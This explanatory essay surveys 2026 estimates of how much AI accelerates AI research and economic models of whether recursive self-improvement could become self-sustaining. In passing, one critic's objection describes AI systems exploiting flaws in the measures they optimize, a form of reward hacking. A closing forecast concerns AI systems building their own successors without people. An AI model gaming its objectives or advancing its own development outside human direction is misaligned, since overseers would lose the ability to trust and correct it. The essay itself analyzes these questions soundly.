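Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

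The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but Anthropic uses a doubling as an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's agent workdays

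The invented company's figure of 3,100 is based on the ratio at OpenAI, whose research organization ran 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an agent workday is eight hours of agent running time. Eight hours spent on a failed approach therefore count as much as eight hours spent finding a better training method.

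Measuring AI labor by runtime can also understate it. If a faster model does in one hour what an older one did in four, measured AI labor falls by three quarters although the company gets the same work. Counting completed tasks would avoid both problems, provided the tasks were equally difficult.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. It warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep pace with these gains, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

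OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) separates inputs such as agent use from outputs such as code, experiments and scores on an OpenAI version of the ECI. It reports that agents' success rate on delegated tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%.

Doubling the success rate can much more than double the human time saved, because people have to check failed work as well as good work. Suppose a researcher delegates 100 tasks that would each take three hours, spends half an hour checking each result, and redoes the failures by hand.

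| Success rate | Human hours saved | Hours spent checking | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 69 | 50 | 19 |
| 46% | 138 | 50 | 88 |

The net saving rises more than fourfold. The researcher now needs 212 hours to do 300 hours' worth of work, a 1.4-fold speedup on these tasks. The real gain could be larger, because agents may leave useful partial work when they fail, or smaller, because some mistakes will get past the check. Researchers also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, so the success rate may understate how much better the agents have become.

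The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. As agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more of their time on the work where agents help least. Doubling the number of agents would then add little until they improved at that work.

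Agents can also be expensive. According to Udinmwen, researchers spent up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. If a researcher costs the company $4,000 per working day, that would pay for nearly six more researchers. So even counting AI labor by its cost can give a large number for the heaviest users. The $23,000 figure is a maximum and doesn't show what the average researcher spends.

### Why code volume overstates research gains

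Anthropic has published the most dramatic figures about code. In *When AI builds itself*, the company reported that each engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Its October securities filing put the third-quarter figure at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Anthropic itself said the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Evidence from other software projects supports this. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases.

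Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to calculate how much research the extra code was worth. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the method and the conclusion. The calculation divides a researcher's job into coding and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing, and combines them in a Cobb-Douglas formula, the kind economists use for labor and capital:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

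The exponents come from a guess that researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI. If they now produce 8 times as much code and the same amount of other work, their output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This factor is the uplift from AI tools.

The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, but nobody has measured it. Kwa found that other values change the result surprisingly little. If coding can't replace other work, researchers spend less time on it once it gets faster. They would produce 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free up a lot of time for other work. If coding can easily replace other work, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speedup is enough to explain the increase in code.

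The result is robust because of a mathematical coincidence that holds only when the increase in code is close to 7.4-fold. The same model gives a much wider range for the 45-fold increase.

| Elasticity | Share of time spent coding, with 8× code | Uplift with 8× code | Uplift with 45× code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 83% | 2.91 | 12.2 |

Taken at face value, the middle row implies that researchers became more than twice as productive from one quarter to the next. METR, which was inside Anthropic for half of that quarter, judged that progress was about twice as fast as before. New models take time to train, so some of the benefit may not have reached the index yet, but it seems more likely that much of the added code was worth less than the earlier code.

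#### Longer code and less useful code

AI-written programs may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial of early 2025, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code had grown longer by the same factor, the real increase would have been 4.4-fold instead of 8-fold. Kwa doubts that this explains most of the rise. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level. Code per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that.

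People also write programs that they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Such code may be useful, but much less so than code a researcher would have written by hand.

When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the estimated uplift was between 2.3 and 2.7. Also correcting for longer programs lowered it to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and AI help with tasks other than coding would raise it. If AI made the rest of the job just 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.83 would become 3.22.

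Uplift for a researcher is still larger than the speedup of research as a whole, because research also needs computing. Kwa uses a rule suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55 and compute has an exponent of 0.45. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research 1.77-fold, and doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of about 3.5. This may be why Anthropic reported in April that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, even though its engineers were merging many times more code.

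#### The share of work that Claude leads

In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If people would otherwise have done that 26%, and now spend the time on the rest, the company gets 1/0.74, or 1.35 times, as much done. This is well below METR's estimate of AI's effect, but the two are compatible because the 1.35 leaves out Claude's help with much of the work that people lead. But if Claude mostly leads tasks that staff would have skipped, even 1.35 is too high. The trend in the share is more useful than its level, as long as the raters applied the same standard in both months.

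### What researchers report and what trials measure

Companies can also ask people how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which the median respondent reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. The median reported speedup was 3-fold. METR had expected the speedup to be larger than the gain in value, since people use AI most on the tasks it makes easy. For example, a researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take may learn only a little more from the ten than from the one.

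Anthropic staff gave higher estimates. In a March 2026 staff survey about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced the following month, the median respondent estimated a 4-fold increase in their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay calls a speedup of that size very unlikely.

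Other answers were more modest. METR points out that in the material Anthropic published on the model, only 4 of 18 respondents thought it could replace an entry-level researcher, even after three months of work on the software around it. *My picture of the present in AI*, published before the announcement, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

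METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and their framing may have affected the answers. METR also drew on its own experience that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work.

That experience came mainly from METR's trial in early 2025. METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took about 20% longer with it. Some of the slowdown was due to inexperience with the tools, which is unlikely to apply at an AI company in 2026.

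The survey allows a rough correction for this error in 2026. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial, and twice as valuable in March 2026. If the true figure for 2025 was 0.83, as in the trial, and respondents overstated the 2026 figure by the same proportion, the true 2026 figure would be about 1.3. But the survey and the trial covered different people and tasks, and users may have become better at judging AI's effect with practice, so this correction could easily be too large.

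METR started a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but in February it explained why the results were unreliable (METR 2026). A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who joined, and it could not accurately measure the time some developers spent on each task.

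The refusals probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose half of all developers become three times as productive with AI and the other half 1.2 times. If the first group doesn't take part, the trial finds a gain of 20%, while the average gain across all developers is 110%. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because more people become unwilling to give it up. In its February 2026 progress report, METR nevertheless presents newer models as speeding developers up, unlike those of early 2025.

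METR's latest pilot study compares an older model with a newer one, so no one has to work without AI. This comparison would show how much uplift grew between the two models, but the total also depends on the older model's uplift, which would have to be estimated separately.

### AI labor in chip design

AI systems now also do some chip design work, including for the processor company AMD, as OpenAI described in a November 2026 report. The chip study's method would count these systems at their cost, like earlier design software, and attribute the rest of their contribution to research productivity. The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured could then slow or reverse, even if each new generation of chips took more work than the last.

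The effect of AI agents is easier to measure in chip design than in language-model research. Engineers can simulate a circuit's speed, power use and size before it is made, so a company could give the same part of a chip to two teams, one with agents and one without, and compare their results and hours. Language-model researchers often have to wait for a large training run to learn whether an idea worked.

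Speeding up one stage of a project has a limited effect on the whole. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design, including six to lay out its circuits. If agents cut the layout to one month and nothing else changes, the design takes 19 months, and the company can finish chips about 1.26 times as fast. To finish them twice as fast, it would also have to cut the other 18 months to 11, and much of those 18 months may be spent checking that the chip will work.

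Better designs also don't necessarily put more transistors on a chip, because that depends largely on manufacturing. If AI labor made a processor twice as fast with the same number of transistors, the chip study's measure would show no progress. Anyone applying the study's method to AI-assisted design would have to measure performance per dollar or per watt, and would get a different r from the 5 that transistor counts gave.

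## What the measurements imply for AI feedback loops

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The explosion might not happen if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find. Economists have tried to judge which effect is stronger by combining the return to research, r, with increasingly detailed assumptions about how much research AI can do.

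### From full automation to partial automation

In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones derived conditions under which automation by AI could make economic growth accelerate. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome in their model as a contest between diminishing returns and a machine's ability to improve itself. Applying the 2017 conditions to AI required a measured value of r.

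Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the question for software in Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They considered AI systems that could do all of AI development, from choosing research questions to testing new models. With a fixed supply of chips, the progress made by such systems would accelerate if r exceeded 1. Davidson and Thomas Houlden also assumed full automation in a second paper that year, on how fast and how large the acceleration would be.

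Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates about a 50% chance that better software alone could sustain an acceleration. With full automation, this roughly means that r is as likely to be above 1 as below it.

AI companies are still far from full automation, and Tadepalli argues that the older models are a poor guide to the period before it. Those models treat research labor as a single quantity, so enough first-year students could replace the best researcher at OpenAI. Tadepalli instead divides research into many necessary tasks, some of which only people can do. The table applies Tadepalli's formula, with an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, to a company whose human staff stays the same. It shows research output as a multiple of what the staff would produce alone.

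| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labor 10 times the human staff | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3× | 5.5× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 11× | 68× | 366× |

In the first row, going from 10 to 100 times the AI labor adds little, because the company is waiting for people to finish the other half of the tasks. But if AI labor only equals the human staff, output can at most double, however many tasks AI can do, because the same computing has to cover all of them.

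Progress therefore accelerates in the long run only if two returns both exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and it corresponds to Eth and Davidson's r. The capability return is the number of times the limit in the last column doubles for the same increase in effort. Tadepalli estimated the efficiency return from published figures on algorithmic efficiency, and the capability return from the spread of research task lengths and METR's time horizons, which have doubled every four to seven months.

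The estimated efficiency return was 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and the estimated capability return was 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22). Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing everything else would remove only 24%.

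The 49% is probably too high as a forecast, because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training. It also assumes that the share of tasks only people can do shrinks at a steady rate as the technology improves. If AI can never do some tasks, the limit in the last column stops rising.

### Three numbers that have to multiply to more than 1

Tadepalli's condition concerns where current trends would eventually lead. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. Their condition is:

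return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first term is r. The second is the proportional rise in research effort when a company's best model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The third is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

| Term | Value | Basis |
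|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research effort both triple each year |
| Effort per ECI point | 0.09 | A fourfold uplift over 16 points |
| ECI points per 2.7-fold gain in efficiency | 6.5 | How scores rise with training compute |

The product is 0.585, or about 0.6. One trip around the loop shows what this means:

1. Better methods double algorithmic efficiency.
2. The doubling adds 4.5 ECI points, because a doubling is about 0.69 of a 2.7-fold gain.
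3. Each point adds 9% to research effort, so effort rises by 50%, or about 0.6 of a doubling.
4. With r at 1, research has become hard enough to need a full doubling of effort to keep up the old pace. It gets only 0.6 of one, so progress slows unless people or computing make up the difference.

The product doesn't depend on the size of an ECI point. If Epoch AI rescaled the index so that every gain was twice as many points, the third term would double and the second would halve.

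For the third term, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that better methods raise capability exactly as much as the training compute they save. The assumption fails if methods help large training runs more than small ones, as they did in experiments by Gundlach's team.

#### Where the 9% comes from

The middle term is the least certain, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it. They therefore calculated how large it would need to be for the loop to sustain itself. With r at 1, each ECI point would have to add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

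A comparison of two moments in Claude's history tested whether this was realistic. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its coding agent Claude Code, when studies hadn't clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift in the survey about Mythos Preview. A fourfold uplift over 16 points is a gain of about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken an uplift of about 12-fold with continuous compounding.

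The comparison is rough, partly because the survey and the 16 points refer to different models. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes researchers' own output rather than total research effort. Under Kwa's rule for converting one into the other, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 2.1-fold. Each ECI point then adds 4.8% to research effort, and the product falls to 0.3. With Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift, the product is 0.2.

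But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose AI had made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first 10 points and four times as productive after all 16. Effort would have grown by 4% per point over the first 10 points and by 16% per point over the last 6, and the second rate is just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

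Their paper also suggests estimating the middle term from spending. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the term equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers times the extra AI labor that one ECI point is worth. Older studies imply that a point is worth 15 to 30% more AI labor. At 30%, running AI researchers would have to take up half the research budget to reach the threshold. At 15%, even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No company has published the share, and a point may be worth more AI labor for today's models than for those in the older studies.

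### How much the answer depends on the growth rates

Cunningham and colleagues published only the first row of the next table. The other rows change the growth rates used to calculate r but keep Cunningham and colleagues' other numbers.

| Efficiency grows each year by | Research effort grows each year by | r | Product | Effort per ECI point needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | 0.6 | 15% |
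| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | 1.2 | 7% |
| 1.5× | 3× | 0.4 | 0.2 | 42% |
| 3× | 2× | 1.6 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 10× | 5× | 1.4 | 0.8 | 11% |

Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth, 10-fold a year, raises the product from 0.6 to 1.2. The slowest published estimate, 1.5-fold a year, lowers it to 0.2. The published estimates of efficiency growth therefore allow almost any conclusion by themselves, which agrees with Tadepalli's simulations.

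The 1.2 is less certain than it looks because its inputs depend on one another. If a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points, 10-fold annual growth in efficiency would add 15 points a year without any extra training compute. If models have gained less than that from better methods, either the 10-fold figure or the 6.5 is too high. OpenAI has quickly expanded its use of AI for internal coding, so research effort may also have grown more than threefold. The last row shows that fivefold growth in effort would bring the product back below 1.

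In a note for METR, two of the nine economists behind the calibration call it a very loose first draft. They don't think the evidence rules out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why past returns may not hold once AI does the research

The first term comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. Using it to predict what AI researchers would achieve assumes that their work would get harder in the same way people's did.

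Estimating r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort also assumes a steady path, which a sudden influx of AI labor would disturb. Suppose efficiency and effort have both tripled each year for a long time, with λ and β both at 0.5. Then AI agents raise the growth of effort to ninefold a year. At first efficiency still triples each year, so the division gives an r of 0.5, although the true value is still 1. Two years later it would give about 0.9. Data from the first months would therefore make the loop look half as strong as it was. For Stockfish, the same method overestimated r.

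The number of researchers could also grow beyond anything in the historical data. Growth models usually assume that each doubling of the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. A laboratory may find enough separate projects for everyone when it grows from 1,000 researchers to 2,000, but may not when it grows from 10 million to 20 million. In that case λ would fall, even if it had been constant in the past.

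A fixed supply of chips could change the kind of research done as well as the amount. Many past discoveries worked best in large training runs, but companies were planning ever larger runs and had good reason to look for such methods. If AI researchers couldn't get more chips, they could look for methods that improve small runs instead. Cunningham and colleagues mention this as a way rapid acceleration might still happen, though nobody knows how many methods of this kind exist.

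#### Progress on the tasks that are easy to check

Current AI systems do best on tasks where a program can check the answer quickly, such as speeding up a calculation. Choosing a new design for a model usually isn't that kind of task. Cunningham and colleagues show how this difference could end an acceleration. Suppose training has two necessary stages that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only the first. If it makes that stage 100 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency almost doubles. Further work on the first stage could then save at most another 0.5 units.

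Some improvements also have a natural limit. If the programs that run on AI chips use half of the chips' potential speed, perfecting those programs can at most double how fast they run.

A similar mismatch could arise between AI research and the rest of the economy. The loop needs AI systems that are good at improving algorithms, and these might advance rapidly while systems for messier work do not. Progress in algorithmic efficiency, mathematics and programming would then accelerate, but medicine or construction might change much less. The ECI could then rise quickly and overstate how much more useful the models had become in general.

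### Speed-ups, spurts and self-sustaining acceleration

Several processes can double the pace of AI progress for a while. The table shows four hypothetical cases in which the human workforce and the supply of computing stay fixed. In each case, r is 1, β is 0.5, and the pace of progress is relative to the pace before the change.

| | At the start | After efficiency doubles 5 times | After 10 doublings |
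|---|---|---|---|
| A tool doubles the pace once and never improves | 2 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Loop with a product of 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Product of 1.2 for 5 doublings, then 0.6 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Product of 1.2 throughout | 1 | 1.4 | 2 |

The tool in the first row gives the fastest start, but its benefit doesn't grow, and rising difficulty brings the pace back to its old level after two doublings. In Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model, agents provide this kind of limited saving until a better generation of agents arrives. The third row shows a spurt, which looks exactly like self-sustaining acceleration until the easy gains run out.

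Even in the last case, progress accelerates gradually. If efficiency triples each year at the start, the pace of progress takes about four and a half years to double. A higher product or a higher β would shorten that time, but crossing the threshold need not produce a visible jump.

A product below 1 can also speed up progress a great deal if people and computing keep increasing. With a product of 0.6, each gain leads to another 0.6 as large, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. The loop therefore raises the long-run growth rate to about 2.5 times what the growth in people and computing would have produced alone. METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before fits a product of 0.5, but it would also fit the early part of a self-sustaining acceleration, so it doesn't show whether the threshold has been crossed.

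*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a model from the study of stability. The model uses a ratio that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It divides the research productivity that an improvement adds by the productivity lost because further progress is harder. When the ratio is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of AI systems to the next. More money, researchers or chips can speed up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for crossing that threshold.

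The time between generations limits how quickly such growth can happen. If each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large, but a company needs six months to turn an improvement into a better AI researcher, gains can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that capabilities can't approach infinity at a fixed date unless generation time rapidly shrinks toward zero. If the first generation took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the last, an infinite number of generations would fit into two years. But if training and testing always take at least a month, there can never be more than 12 generations a year. Progress could still be faster than exponential, a possibility that Ord thinks other researchers have neglected.

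### Linked loops through software, chips and investment

AI can also help design chips, and companies can use the money it earns to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one field raises productivity in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of research elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent this if automation advanced quickly enough.

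A simplified version shows how a little automation in another field could matter so much. Suppose AI labor grows in proportion to both the efficiency of software and the computing power of chips. AI does all the software research, where r is 0.8, so the software loop fades by itself. In chip research, where r is 5, doubling AI labor adds only 5% of a doubling to research effort. One doubling of AI labor then produces:

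0.8 doublings from software + (5 × 0.05) doublings from chips = 1.05 doublings

The total is just above 1, so each round is slightly larger than the last. Because the return in chips is high, even a small contribution from AI matters. But the r of 5 is for transistors per chip, while the supply of AI labor depends on computing power per dollar. If r for computing power per dollar were 2.6, the total would be 0.93 and progress would still fade.

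Factory delays mostly affect when the chip loop starts to matter. A better design doesn't help AI research until a manufacturer has produced the chips and a company has installed them. In Burtsev's basic model, such a delay slows growth above the threshold but doesn't move the threshold itself. If a linked loop returned 1.5 times each gain after three years, that gain could grow by at most 14% a year. So during the first year or two after automation, acceleration would depend almost entirely on software, however high the return in chips.

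Forethought's three estimates follow the same logic. The software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and the production of more chips about 80%. Chip production doesn't depend on finding ideas, since a company can build a second factory from the plans of the first. The loops with better odds are also slower. All three estimates are the researchers' judgments, not measurements.

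Improvements at one company can also lead to improvements at another. In Burtsev's model, two laboratories can each be below the threshold while the pair is above it. If every gain at one laboratory leads to further gains 0.6 times as large there and 0.5 times as large at its rival, the further gains total 1.1 times the original. Secrecy would then weaken the loop, and open publication or staff changing jobs would strengthen it.

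#### How strong the investment loop would have to be

In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' condition, the investment loop adds to the software loop. Their software product of 0.6 is about 0.4 short of the threshold of 1. If each 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds 6.5 ECI points, the investment loop closes that gap when each additional ECI point raises a company's budget by about 6%. At that rate, better models would have had to raise Anthropic's budget a little under threefold over the 16 points that Claude gained.

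That is not a demanding figure for one company. Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of about threefold a year at AI companies. But some of that growth would have happened without better models, as more customers learned to use the existing ones. The companies' budgets also still depend heavily on outside investors.

What works for one company may also fail for the whole industry, because a single company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but all of them together can't. Data centers also need electricity and local consent, and opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. The wider economy would have to pay for continued expansion, but its growth has so far responded little to AI. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their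 firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

### Arguments about whether the loop can sustain itself

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) warns that an expanding workforce of AI researchers could produce successive speed-ups, but acknowledges that limits on computing and data could slow the process. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), the authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they urge governments to act.

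The technology writer Ramez Naam published a sceptical answer the same month. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the terms used here, this puts the product between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the 0.6 of Cunningham and colleagues but close to what their method gives after corrections for exaggerated uplift. Naam still expects very rapid progress, admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and wants better data.

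Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's case as four arguments:

- AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Diminishing returns mean that each gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before.
- Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing and money.
- AI progress shows no sign of accelerating.

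The last argument, which relies on an absence of acceleration, has weakened the most since METR's report on Anthropic appeared in November, even though much of the report's evidence isn't public.

One would expect exponentially growing resources whenever β is above 0, and r already accounts for this. A sceptic who cites both a low r and the rising cost of progress is partly counting the same difficulty twice. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, found that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has become more expensive, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. If so, self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than if ideas were getting easier to find, but it is still possible.

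The most important disagreement is about the tasks that AI can't do. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them with the hard-to-define work between tasks. People would remain the bottleneck even if AI did every specified task. Narayanan points to programming, where many teams now use AI to write nearly all their code but deliver software only moderately faster. Benjamin Jones (2025), one of the three economists behind the 2017 conditions, likewise finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are.

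In Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even if people always keep some of the tasks, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. If Narayanan is right that a core of work resists automation, that share stops shrinking and the feedback loop eventually fades. So the length of tasks that AI can complete today matters less than whether AI is becoming able to do the hardest parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. This suggests that AI can develop research judgment, although choosing between options at one point in a project is easier than directing the whole project.

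Friction could weaken the loop even without such a core. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding agents and computing power will produce more repetition and wasted effort, so AI would become central to AI development but would not set off a runaway process. In the growth equation, this means a low λ, perhaps one that falls as the number of agents rises.

#### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

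Dwarkesh Patel, who worked with Han on the experiments comparing old and new training data, gives the most detailed reply to the sceptics. In 2023 the best models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Patel expects models to improve at AI research in the same way, because persistence and ideas from neighboring fields help there too, and because researchers can often check the results.

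*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) names several such checks, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. A system that is good only at raising these scores might still produce models that are better at everything, because learning methods tend to be useful beyond their original purpose. For example, researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it later proved useful for generating images. This answers the worry that AI will accelerate only in narrow fields. Patel expects future systems to deliver as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

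Cindy Wu, a critic whom Patel answers, objects that defining a good measure is most of the work. A system that optimizes a poor measure will learn to exploit its flaws. Patel's examples are harder to exploit than an ordinary benchmark, but some take far more computing to test than others. A computer can check many proofs in minutes, while testing a new training method may take a large training run. The comparison with mathematics is therefore strongest for improvements that researchers can test with little computing. AI could make rapid progress on those and still have to wait for enough computing power to test the rest.

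Patel also replies to the claim that progress depends on data that AI can't supply. In the experiments with Han, most of the gain from newer text came from better filtering and from synthetic material, which AI researchers produce without expertise in other subjects. AI systems could plausibly take over that work. The problems and answers that companies buy from doctors and scientists may be harder to replace.

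People who follow the field consider either outcome possible. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028. These predictions are compatible, because a system could build its successor without people even if each generation took longer to build than the last.
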